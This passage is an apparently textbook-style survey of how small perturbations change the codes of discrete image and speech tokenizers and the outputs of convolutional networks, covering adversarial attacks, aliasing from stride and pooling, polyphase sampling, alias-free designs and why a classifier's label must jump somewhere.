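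The excess matters more when a layer pools over a whole feature map. With β = 20, it can reach 0.35 for a 32 × 32 map. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) uses the average of the exponentials instead of their sum, which lowers the result by exactly (ln n)/β. Pooling a map with the same value everywhere then returns that value. The paper also allows β to be learned during training.

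### How often codes change

Codes change far more often than the images' appearance suggests. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) wanted to hide a watermark in the codes of generated images, which works only if encoding the finished image recovers most of the original codes. They decoded 1,000 generated code sequences into images, altered the images in various ways and encoded them again.

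| Change to the image | Codes that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 31% |
| Blur | 26% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 17% |
| Doubled brightness | 11% |
| Rotation by 10° | 2% |
| Cropping or mirroring | 1% |

A third of the codes changed even when the image was unaltered. Training a tokenizer ensures that images are preserved through encoding and decoding, which doesn't guarantee that codes stay the same when they are decoded and encoded again. The figures for mirroring and cropping are less informative about borders, since these operations move the content to other positions in the grid.

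Smaller shifts can change codes too. In *Exploration into Translation-Equivariant Image Quantization*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that VQGAN, a successor of the VQ-VAE, gave the same picture of a digit different codes when they moved it to another place in the image. They attribute this to small errors that arise when the encoder shrinks the feature maps.

Speech tokenizers have the same problem. In *StableToken*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings and counted how many codes they would have to insert, delete or replace to recover the original sequence. For existing tokenizers trained on speech recognition, the average was between 26% and 39% of the sequence. For a tokenizer that can use one, three or eight codebooks in succession, the averages were 27%, 45% and 62% respectively. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) also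 found later codebooks less consistent when the same stretch of audio was encoded with and without the surrounding audio.

This is partly because each successive codebook encodes the remainder left by the previous ones. If the first codebook contains the values 0 and 1, a feature of 0.49 is nearest to 0 and leaves a remainder of 0.49, while a feature of 0.51 is nearest to 1 and leaves −0.49. The next codebook receives very different numbers in the two cases and will probably pick different codes. But if it represents the remainders accurately, the sums 0 + 0.49 and 1 − 0.49 are almost equal, so a decoder that adds the two values receives nearly the same input even when both codes change.

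### When a changed code does harm

The number of changed codes is therefore a poor measure of damage. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on MedITok, a tokenizer with UniTok's design trained on medical images. Both push each feature towards the nearest border, but one gains nothing from pushing further once the feature's code has changed, while the other keeps pushing. The researchers then gave the attacked images to LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical scans. The table covers questions about image type and body part that the model had answered correctly for the unaltered images.

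| Perturbation | Maximum change per pixel | Codes changed | Distance features moved | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2/255 | 28.3% | not given | 99% |
| Stops at the border | 2/255 | 99.5% | 24.9 | 96% |
| Keeps pushing | 2/255 | 98.7% | 50.6 | 59% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 74.6% | not given | 98% |
| Stops at the border | 8/255 | 100% | 38.6 | 98% |
| Keeps pushing | 8/255 | 100% | 71.3 | 1% |

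Changing every code did almost no harm as long as the features stayed fairly close to their original positions. This is consistent with the triangle inequality, since a feature that crosses a nearby border gets a similar code, and only a feature that moves far can get a very different one. The experiment used only 20 images from each of three collections, but the gap between 98% and 1% is too large to be due to chance.

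Results for generated images also suggest that many jumps are short. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) groups codes into clusters and reports that when re-encoding changes a code, the new code is usually in the same cluster.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the classifier uses the selected codes. Loughzali and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). At 2/255, the attack that keeps pushing lowered the AUC from 0.919 to 0.239 for a classifier that used MedITok's codes directly, but only from 0.954 to 0.923 for one that used the decoded image. A different attack used the correct diagnoses and targeted the decoded image. Although it changed fewer codes (81%), it reduced the AUC for decoded images to 0.000, while leaving the direct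 classifier at 0.744.

The results are similar for ordinary photographs. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked TiTok by moving its features as far as possible. At 4/255, an average of 127 of the 128 codes changed in images that fooled a classifier built on TiTok, and 126 changed in images that did not. Under AutoAttack with copied gradients at 2/255, the same classifier's accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes fell from 93.6% to 2.6%, and the accuracy of UniTok's classifier fell from 99.2% to 0.0%.

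These tokenizers are clearly not robust, but neither are ordinary networks without a codebook, such as the ReLU network that Xiao and colleagues' attacks reduced to 0.0% accuracy. The encoder causes the large movements of the features, before any code is chosen.

### Keeping codes stable

The most direct remedy is to make the encoder less sensitive. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained it to give a perturbed image nearly the same features as the original encoder gave the unperturbed one. This requires no labels, and the codebook and all later components can stay unchanged. After training with changes of up to 8/255, UniTok correctly labelled 97.8% of the unaltered images from the ten easy classes and 82.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. On the full set of ImageNet classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell more, from 67.3% to 58.3%, while robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 23.6%.

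The TiTok encoders trained at this strength are less stable than the attack on their features suggests. That attack changed an average of 0.0 codes, but AutoAttack at 4/255 still lowered the larger TiTok classifier's accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8%. Identical codes give identical labels, so AutoAttack must have changed some of the codes.

A similar defence failed when Loughzali and colleagues tested it. Their retrained encoders resisted the kind of attack used in training, but an attack with copied gradients reduced the AUC for decoded images to about zero on every tokenizer with a learned codebook. They had trained on only 128 images with perturbations computed in advance, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the whole ImageNet training set and computed new perturbations throughout. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement.

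Loughzali and colleagues also tried adding noise at the selection step and taking a majority vote over repeated choices. This method can certify that a prediction is stable, but a stable classifier isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. For one tokenizer, the method certified at least 98% of images in two collections while the accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

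Voting works better in Song and colleagues' speech tokenizer, where the vote is part of the training. Five parallel branches each turn a feature into 13 numbers and keep only their signs, as 13 bits. A majority vote then sets each bit separately. In one example, three of the five branches produced a wrong code, but no bit was wrong in more than two branches, so the vote recovered the correct code. During training, a minority of the branches receive a noisy recording, and a consensus loss pulls all the branches towards their average.

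Types of noise absent from training changed 24.5% of the sequence produced by a single-branch version. Five branches reduced this to 21.5%, training with noise to 17.4% and the consensus loss to 11.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the branches to ignore noise rather than from the vote. A speech recogniser built on the full tokenizer got 20.3% of words wrong when unfamiliar noise was as loud as the speech, compared with 29.9% for the baseline. The recognisers performed about equally well on clean recordings.

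For their watermark, Jovanović and colleagues retrained the decoder together with a copy of the encoder, so that encoding a decoded image would return the original codes. The share of unchanged codes in untouched images rose from 66% to generally above 80%, with no loss of image quality. Generation still uses the old codebook, so the image generator needs no retraining.

Moving the codes apart also makes changes rarer. Shin and colleagues trained the codes to be orthogonal, which puts unit-length codes √2 apart. Small errors then rarely carried a feature across a border, and a generator trained on the codes drew the requested digit correctly 93% of the time instead of 81%. However, the tokenizer used only 14 codes instead of 252 and reproduced fine detail slightly less well. The remaining jumps should also be larger, by the geometry of the two-code example.

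*Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) trains the decoder to tolerate wrong codes. It replaces a share of the codes in some training images with randomly chosen near neighbours, so the decoder learns to produce a good image anyway. This doesn't change the distances between codes, but it reduces the effect on the finished image when a feature switches to a nearby code. It offers less protection against an attack that moves features far enough to select a distant code.

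## Small shifts of the image: stride, max-pooling and choosing the sampling grid

Shin and colleagues traced the changes in shifted digits' codes to the steps that shrink an encoder's feature maps. Ordinary classifiers contain the same steps, and moving a photograph by a single pixel can change the label they assign. This can happen even if every layer before the final choice of label is continuous. A shift that looks tiny can change many pixel values greatly, and a layer that shrinks a map then keeps only some of the results.

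### A sliding maximum, then discarded positions

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling in pairs gives 0 1 0 1. After a circular shift one place to the right, which moves the last number to the front, each pair contains a 1, so the output is 1 1 1 1.

To find the cause, Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum within a window at every position along the row, and the second discards every other result.

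| | Original row | Row shifted by one place |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Sliding maximum | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| Every other position | 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 |

The sliding maximum shifts one place with the input and is otherwise unchanged. The outputs differ because the layer always keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh positions, which now hold different numbers.

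Engineers call this effect aliasing. In the sliding maximum of the original row, the odd positions average 0.5 and the even positions 1, so the row contains a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 around the overall average of 0.75. Once half the positions are gone, this component looks like a constant, either −0.25 or +0.25 depending on the shift. Similarly, wheels in films seem to spin backwards because the camera takes too few frames per turn. The remedy, given by the sampling theorem, is to sample at no less than twice the highest frequency in the signal.

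The maximum also contributes, because it creates the alternation. The odd and even positions in the input row both average 0.5. Keeping every other number without taking maxima would give 0 1 0 1 before the shift and 1 0 1 0 after it, which is the same pattern shifted by one place.

In this example, shifting the row by one place changes four of the eight inputs by 1, a Euclidean change of 2, and two of the four outputs by 1, a Euclidean change of 1.41. The pooling layer shrinks the change, in keeping with its Lipschitz constant of 1. With linear interpolation between neighbours, a shift of t places turns the input into (t, 0, 1 − t, 1, t, 0, 1 − t, 1). The pooled output is then (t, 1, t, 1), which changes smoothly from 0 1 0 1 to 1 1 1 1 as t goes from 0 to 1.

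Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that a shift nobody notices can still be a large change in an ℓp norm. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is a change of 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255 common in tests of adversarial perturbations.

Shifting the row by two places only moves the pooled output by one. Each further layer with stride 2 doubles the shift needed for this, so a network with five such layers responds consistently only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Whether other shifts matter depends on the image and the filters.

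### How often one pixel changes the label

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's label on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to the network's input size, then repeated this with the square moved by one pixel. In another, they shrank the whole photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The table shows the results for networks from two software libraries.

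| Network | Library | Ordinary crop | Small image on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Every image moved by the same single pixel, with no search for a harmful shift. Some labels may have changed only because two labels had nearly equal probabilities, but the probability that a network gave to its top label also changed, by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points for crops and 3 to 9 points for small images on black.

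These networks were trained on randomly placed crops, and Azulay and Weiss found that they had learned to ignore shifts, but mainly for images that resembled the training photographs. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the centre. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label for crops with close counterparts in the training set, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical crops.

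The instability also grew with depth. When the researchers trained classifiers on the output of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of labels, and the share rose for deeper layers.

The most direct evidence against discarding positions comes from a small network that Azulay and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10 without stride. Its predicted label stayed the same under every shift, and it was about as accurate as the version with stride, at roughly 80%. This network still has kinks and a final choice of label, so those alone do not produce the sensitivity to shifts. Removing stride requires much more computation for large images. According to Zhang, computing every position takes 4 times as much work in the second block of a VGG network and 256 times as much in the fifth.

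### Blurring before discarding

A remedy that needs less computation is to blur the sliding maximum before discarding positions. Zhang calls this blur pooling. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ for each position and its neighbours, the sliding maximum 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 becomes 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. The layer then outputs 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The outputs still differ, but less than before, and both now average 0.75. The blur removes the alternating component because the two outer weights add up to the middle one.

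The same method works for a convolution with stride 2. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, blurs the result and then discards every other position. Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with such layers and measured their consistency, which is how often a network gives two randomly shifted crops of an image the same label. The table gives results for a blur with five weights.

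| Network | Max-pooling layers | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| VGG16 | 5 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0 | 86.5% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

MobileNetV2 has no max-pooling and is less consistent than VGG16, which has five max-pooling layers. The networks differ in many other ways, but this result fits the worked example, in which any layer that discards positions can cause aliasing. Blurring removed about a fifth of ResNet50's disagreements. It also made most of the networks slightly more accurate, which surprised Zhang because blurring removes information.

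Gains were larger on CIFAR-10. A blur of seven weights raised the consistency of a VGG network trained without shifted images from 88.1% to 98.1%. Blurring before the maximum instead of after it worked slightly less well. Learning the weights of a five-weight blur, instead of fixing them, reduced consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%, because ordinary training does not directly reward stability under shifts.

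Even so, when Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred ImageNet networks on small images, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinearities that follow the blur. In their example, a single 1 in a row of zeros passes through a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every other position gives (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies ReLU, the first becomes all zeros and the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 0).

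Chaman and Dokmanić show that a perfect filter would not solve this, because the two sampled rows would still differ and ReLU would cut them off differently. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) has the same limit. It replaces Zhang's approximate blur with a pooling step that provably avoids aliasing, but a later ReLU can reintroduce the high frequencies.

### When the maximum steadies the response

Max-pooling can also reduce aliasing. In networks trained on photographs, many first-layer filters respond to stripes of a certain width and direction. As stripes slide under such a filter, its response rises and falls as A cos φ, where A is the strength of the match and the phase φ is the position within the cycle. A second filter, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, would respond with A sin φ. The square root of the sum of the two squared responses is A, whatever the phase.

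This quantity is the modulus of a complex number whose real and imaginary parts are the two responses. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, prove that it changes little under small shifts. The relative change is at most half the product of the shift in pixels and the width of the filter's frequency band. For a band 0.4 radians per pixel wide, a one-pixel shift along a row or column changes the modulus by at most 20%. The bound holds only if the band is narrow enough for the stride.

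Ordinary networks have no companion filters, but max-pooling can serve a similar purpose. It takes the largest of the responses at several nearby positions, and these responses usually differ in phase. If one of them is close to a crest of the wave, the maximum is close to A. If they all have the same phase, the maximum rises and falls with the wave as much as a single response does.

AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4, and the pooling after it compares 3 × 3 positions. For stripes that are 4 pixels wide per cycle, all nine positions therefore have the same phase. Leterme and colleagues derive the expected relative squared error of the approximation as

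γ² = 3/2 + (1/4π) Σ (sin ω_i − 8 sin(ω_i/2)),

where the ω_i are the gaps between neighbouring phases around the circle. The formula treats all phases of the image as equally likely and A as constant within the window. The table applies it to four kinds of stripes.

| Stripes | Distinct phases | Range of the pooled value | Typical error γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, 4 pixels per cycle | 1 | −A to A | 122% |
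| Vertical, 8 pixels per cycle | 2 | 0 to A | 48% |
| Vertical, 12 pixels per cycle | 3 | 0.5A to A | 23% |
| Tilted, 36 pixels per cycle across and 12 down | 9 | 0.94A to A | 2.7% |

The first two rows are examples of what Leterme and colleagues call pathological frequencies. Most other frequencies give a small error, so pooling makes most of the striped filters more stable. Their bound on how much a shift changes the pooled map relies on an unproven conjecture about the approximation. But in their experiments with a fixed set of striped filters, the pooled maps that stayed close to the modulus were also the ones that changed little under shifts.

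The pathological frequencies arise because the network takes the maximum over only a few positions. The maximum over a continuous window at least one full cycle wide would always fall on a crest. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of such continuous maxima and extends it from shifts to rotations, changes of scale and other affine transformations. The theory bounds the change in each pooled response by the size of the transformation, which is more useful here than a bound based on pixel changes.

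Their pooling covers a limited range of transformations, because a network that ignored all rotations could not tell a 6 from a 9. In experiments on artificial data modelled on tropical cyclones, it did better with few training examples than ordinary convolutional networks trained on transformed copies of the images.

### What training does to stability

Pooling layers were long thought to make networks stable under small distortions. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, tested this by warping images. They moved a grid of control points at random, by up to 10 pixels in each direction on ImageNet and 2 on CIFAR-10, and interpolated smoothly between them. For each layer, they compared how far warping an image moved the layer's output with the typical distance between its outputs for two different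 images.

Networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to warping before training, but after training, networks with and without pooling had nearly the same sensitivity in every layer. On CIFAR-10, this was true of five ways of shrinking the maps, including keeping only the top left value of each 2 × 2 block. Training made the pooled networks more sensitive than they were at the start, which suggests that pooling initially provides more stability than the task requires.

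The filters account for much of this convergence. A smooth filter, whose neighbouring weights are similar, acts like a coarser filter combined with a blur. When Ruderman and colleagues smoothed the random filters of an untrained network, the network became less sensitive to warping. Training on photographs also made filters smoother, and the different designs reached similar levels of smoothness. On artificial tasks, stronger distortions within each class led to smoother filters. In networks trained on random labels, smoothness depended largely on how the network shrank its maps, so the convergence seems to come from the task.

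These measurements average over random warps, so they don't rule out large effects from particular shifts. Azulay and Weiss found many such effects in trained networks. But the measurements make it unlikely that removing max-pooling from a network would by itself make the trained network much more or less stable.

### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić solve the problem of whole-pixel shifts by adding a selection step. A layer with stride 2 can keep either the odd or the even positions of a row. Ordinary networks always keep the same set, but their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps the set with the larger norm. An image has four such sets, or grids, because the choice applies to both rows and columns.

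In the sliding maximum 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, the odd positions hold 0 1 0 1, with a Euclidean norm of 1.41, and the even positions hold 1 1 1 1, with a norm of 2. APS keeps the even positions because their norm is larger. After a one-place shift, the same four values are in the odd positions, so APS keeps those and again outputs 1 1 1 1.

This works for any whole-pixel shift because the shift only moves the sets of numbers from one grid to another. Their norms stay the same, so APS selects the same set, though its entries may have moved by one position. ReLU then gives the same outputs, which blurring does not guarantee because it only makes the numbers similar. Many networks end by averaging each feature map over all positions, which removes the remaining displacement. In these networks the shift does not change the label, even before training.

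The exact guarantee requires circular shifts and layers that wrap around the image's edges in the same way. When a camera moves, new content enters at one edge and old content leaves at the other, so the images before and after the move don't contain the same pixel values. With ordinary padding and shifted crops, APS was still more consistent than the other methods Chaman and Dokmanić tested.

The weakness of choosing a sampling grid appears when the image shifts gradually. The table shows the circular row 3 0 0 1 as it slides one place to the right with linear interpolation.

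| Shift in pixels | Odd positions | Even positions | APS keeps | Average of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | odd | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | (2.50, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | odd | 1.25 |
| 0.59 | (1.82, 0) | (1.77, 0.41) | odd | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | (1.80, 0) | (1.80, 0.40) | even | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | (1.50, 0) | (2.25, 0.25) | even | 1.25 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | even | 1.50 |

The output is the same for shifts of 0 and 1 pixel, as intended. Between 0.59 and 0.60, the two norms tie and APS switches grids, so the average jumps from 0.91 to about 1.09. With a fixed grid, the average would fall continuously from 1.50 to 0.50. APS removes the difference between whole-pixel shifts but introduces a discontinuity that ordinary stride does not have.

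A gradual one-pixel slide always passes through an exact tie, because the odd positions have the larger norm at one end of the slide, the even positions have it at the other, and both norms change continuously. Chaman and Dokmanić mention exact ties but consider them unimportant, because a randomly chosen image almost never has one. Near a tie, though, a small change to the feature map can flip the choice, whether or not it comes from a shift. The choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if the Euclidean size of the change is less than 1/√2 times the difference between the norms.

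At a tie, the jump is large only if the two grids contain different information. In a smooth feature map, neighbouring positions have similar values, so the two grids give similar results. Blurring before APS should therefore make the jumps smaller, though Chaman and Dokmanić recommend a slight blur because it can improve accuracy.

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, train a small network to score the grids instead of comparing their norms. The network applies the same weights to each grid, so the scores move with the grids when the image shifts. They also record the chosen grid and use it when enlarging the maps again, much as unpooling uses the recorded positions of maxima. On a segmentation task, this made pixel labels move with the image in 100% of cases, 3.3 percentage points more than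 the baselines. The winning grid can still change when scores are nearly tied, so a learned criterion doesn't remove the jumps.

### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

When a camera moves, the scene rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) therefore avoids aliasing at every step instead of choosing a grid. It starts from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and adds an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above a limit, before each layer that discards positions.

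Michaeli and colleagues also replaced ConvNeXt's usual nonlinearity with a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients the network learns. The kink in ReLU creates components of unlimited frequency, so no finite grid can represent its result exactly, but squaring a wave only doubles its frequency, since cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x). Before applying the polynomial, they interpolate the feature map onto a finer grid that can represent the new frequencies. Afterwards, they filter out the high frequencies and return to the original grid.

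They compared the three designs on ImageNet. Consistency is the share of labels that stayed the same after a random half-pixel shift. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every shift tried.

| Network | Unshifted accuracy | Half-pixel consistency | Worst of fractional shifts up to 1 pixel | Worst of half-pixel steps up to 31.5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
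| Baseline | 82.1% | 92.0% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
| APS | 82.1% | 93.2% | 76.3% | 79.7% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

For shifts of at most one pixel, APS was less robust than the baseline, even though whole-pixel shifts did not affect it. Its jumps between grids may contribute to this, but the experiment did not separate them from ordinary aliasing. The ranking reverses when larger shifts are allowed. APS keeps its accuracy of 76.3% when whole pixels are added to the shifts, while the baseline falls to 73.7% even if the larger shifts are limited to half-pixel steps.

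The alias-free network is about one percentage point less accurate on unshifted images. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a change in how the network rescales its values, which they made because the original rescaling also caused aliasing. The polynomial and the ideal filters raised half-pixel consistency from 92.0% to 96.6%. Consistency reached 100% only after the researchers also applied the polynomial on a finer grid. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and labelling an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39, though more specialised code could probably reduce both.

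The 100% figure depends on circular shifts and an ideal form of interpolation. When crops moved by up to 10 pixels, which let new content into the picture, the network was no longer perfectly stable, but its accuracy under the worst shift was still 2.9 percentage points above the baseline and 2 points above APS. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) extends the approach to vision transformers. It makes them stable under fractional shifts by using linear attention, which needs less computation than the usual softmax attention.

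### Why a continuous choice is impossible

A theorem by Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, implies that no criterion can choose a grid without jumping, at least for circular shifts. The paper is about canonicalization, which turns each input into a standard form before a network processes it. All versions of an input that should receive the same output, such as all rotations of a molecule, must have the same standard form, and that form must itself be one of the versions.

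The simplest case in which no continuous standard form exists is a single number x, where x and x + 1 should have the same form. The standard form must be x + k for some whole number k, which may depend on x. If the form is continuous, k must be constant, because it could only change by jumping from one whole number to another. But with a constant k, the standard form of x + 1 is 1 larger than that of x. The usual choice, the fractional part of x, gives x and x + 1 the same form but jumps from almost 1 to 0 at every whole number.

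Dym and colleagues determine which common symmetries allow a continuous standard form for a set of n points in d dimensions.

| Change that should not matter | Continuous standard form |
|---|---|
| Moving all the points together | Yes, by moving the first point to the origin |
| Reordering numbers (d = 1) | Yes, by sorting them |
| Reordering points (n and d at least 2) | No |
| Rotation (d at least 2) | Only if n is less than d |
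| Rotation and reflection | Only if n is at most d |

When points in the plane are sorted by their first coordinate, a tiny movement can change the sorted list by a large amount. This happens if two points have nearly equal first coordinates but very different second coordinates, because the movement can swap their order.

The positive answer for moving points does not apply to images. Moving a point cloud adds the same offset to every point's coordinates. An image stores brightness values at fixed positions, so a circular shift reorders those values instead.

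Another of their theorems covers finite groups of transformations, such as the circular shifts of a row. If the inputs changed by every transformation except "do nothing" form a single connected region, no continuous standard form exists there. This is because, as with whole numbers, a continuous choice among finitely many transformations must be constant throughout the region, but the choice has to change when the input is transformed.

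Dym and colleagues do not discuss circular shifts of images, but the condition holds for any row of three or more numbers. Rows that some shift leaves unchanged, such as 0 1 0 1, form sets with at least two dimensions fewer than the whole space, so they cannot divide the rest of it into separate regions, just as a line cannot divide three-dimensional space. With only two numbers, putting the larger one first gives a continuous standard form.

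The same reasoning applies to choosing a grid. If the choice between odd and even positions follows every one-pixel shift, it must change abruptly at some image, whether it uses a norm or a learned score. Some shift-invariant networks avoid such jumps. The alias-free network has none before its final choice of label, because it never selects a standard form. Averaging a continuous network's outputs over all shifts also gives a continuous result, but requires running the network once for each shift.

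### Averaging over several standard forms

Dym and colleagues propose a compromise between running the network on one standard form of the input and running it on all possible versions. They run it on a moderate number of candidate forms and take a weighted average of the outputs. The weights change continuously and reach zero before a candidate becomes ambiguous.

For points in the plane, each candidate form rotates the whole set until one of the points lies on the positive horizontal axis. This rotation is ambiguous when that point is at the origin, so points close to the origin get no weight. With n points, the network runs at most n times. For reordering n distinct points in d dimensions, n(d − 1) candidates are enough, each sorting the points along a different direction. A direction loses its weight when two points tie along it. For 100 points in the plane, there are 100 candidates,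 compared with about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

They tested the idea on MNIST digits converted into sets of 100 points in random order. A simple network reached 25.5% accuracy without any standard form and 85.6% with the points sorted from left to right. The better of two weighted methods reached 74.2% with a single randomly drawn candidate, 85.9% with an average over five and 88.7% with an average over 25. Continuity brought a gain of about three percentage points over sorting, but only with many more runs of the network. The experiment measured accuracy on new digits, not how the methods respond to small movements near a tie.

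For sampling grids, the remedy would be to run the later layers on each grid separately and average their outputs, with weights that depend continuously on the norms. In the row 3 0 0 1, the two grids give 0.91 and 1.09 at the tie. Their norms are equal there, so each gets a weight of one half and the average is 1.00 on either side.

Mixing the feature maps themselves would take less computation, because the later layers would run only once. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues use such a mixture during training so that gradients reach the network that scores the grids, and gradually sharpen it towards a single choice. But a soft mixture does not keep the exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts. A one-place shift swaps the odd and even positions and moves one of the two sets by a place relative to the other, so the mixture adds different pairs of entries. Averaging the outputs of separate runs avoids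 this, but each layer with stride 2 then requires four runs of everything after it. Five such layers require 4⁵ = 1,024 runs, as many as there are shifts of a 32 × 32 image.

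## The final choice of a label: an unavoidable jump and a measurable distance from it

Averaging over several sampling grids can make a network's scores continuous, but the network must still pick the highest score to output a label. This last step outputs which label scored highest and discards the score itself. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" change from 2.01 and 2.00 to 2.00 and 2.01, the label jumps from "cat" to "dog". The design of the earlier layers cannot remove this jump, but it does affect how far typical images are from it.

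### Why the label has to jump

Suppose a classifier labels image a "cat" and image b "dog". Blending them as (1 − t)a + tb, with t rising from 0 to 1, gives a continuous path of valid images. If the classifier labels the halfway blend "cat", we keep the second half of the path. Otherwise we keep the first half. Either way, the remaining piece starts with a "cat" and ends with an image that has another label. Twenty such steps leave a piece about a millionth as long as the original path. If the halving continues forever, the pieces close in on a single image. The label jumps at that image, because every neighbourhood of it contains both a "cat" and an image with another label.

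Turnbull and Čevora prove this for any connected input space, meaning one that cannot be split into two separate open sets. They call a classifier stable if every input has a neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. For a stable classifier, the inputs labelled "cat" form an open set, and so do all the other inputs together. A connected space cannot be split this way, so a stable classifier can have only one label. They also claim that some points change label under any perturbation, which is too strong, because a point on a straight border can move along the border, or back into its own region, without changing label.

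Image files do not form a connected space, because each brightness number can take only 256 values, but a similar argument still works. We can turn a into b by changing one number at a time by one brightness step. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, this takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. Since a and b have different labels, at least one step must change the label, so two image files that differ by 1/255 in a single number receive different labels.

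A classifier could answer "don't know" near the border between cats and dogs. This keeps the two labels apart but creates new borders around the "don't know" region. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues point out in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that an attacker could still push images into that region. Turnbull and Čevora also blame training data that give only one label to a picture containing both a cat and a dog. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label would avoid that forced choice, but each question would have its own border.

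The proof does not show how close typical images are to a border. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with all the cats near 0.1 and all the dogs near 0.9. A classifier that switches labels at 0.5 leaves both groups about 0.4 from the border, while one that switches at 0.11 leaves the cats only about 0.01 away. Both classifiers label the data correctly, and each has exactly one jump.

### Does higher resolution make borders rarer?

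Turnbull and Čevora argue that the unstable share of inputs vanishes as resolution grows, and they recommend higher resolution as a protection. Their argument starts from a ball of radius ε around an image, in which every point has the same label. Shifting, rotating or mirroring an image should not change its label, so every transformed copy of the ball must have that label too. An image with k numbers has at most about k² such copies. More copies create more places where an image with a different label might be close to a border, which seems to increase the unstable share.

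However, the volume of a ball shrinks much faster than k² grows. It is

π^(k/2) ε^k / Γ(k/2 + 1),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For k = 3,072 and ε = 1, this is less than 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵, while k² is only about 9 million. Turnbull and Čevora conclude that a random input is very unlikely to fall within ε of an unstable point.

This calculation covers the copies of one ball, but a border contains infinitely many points, and each has a ball around it. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge this and reply that the total volume cannot exceed 1, the volume of the cube containing all possible images. But a volume that cannot exceed 1 need not tend to zero. The volume of a single ball also doesn't measure stability, since a ball far from any border is just as small.

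A simple classifier shows that the conclusion can fail. It labels an image "bright" if the average of the image's k numbers is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Shifts, rotations and reflections leave the average unchanged, as the argument requires. For a random point in the cube, the average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√k. The shortest way to the border is to change all k numbers by that amount, a Euclidean distance of √k × 0.29/√k = 0.29 at any resolution. About 92% of the cube lies within 0.5 of the border and 99.9% within 1.

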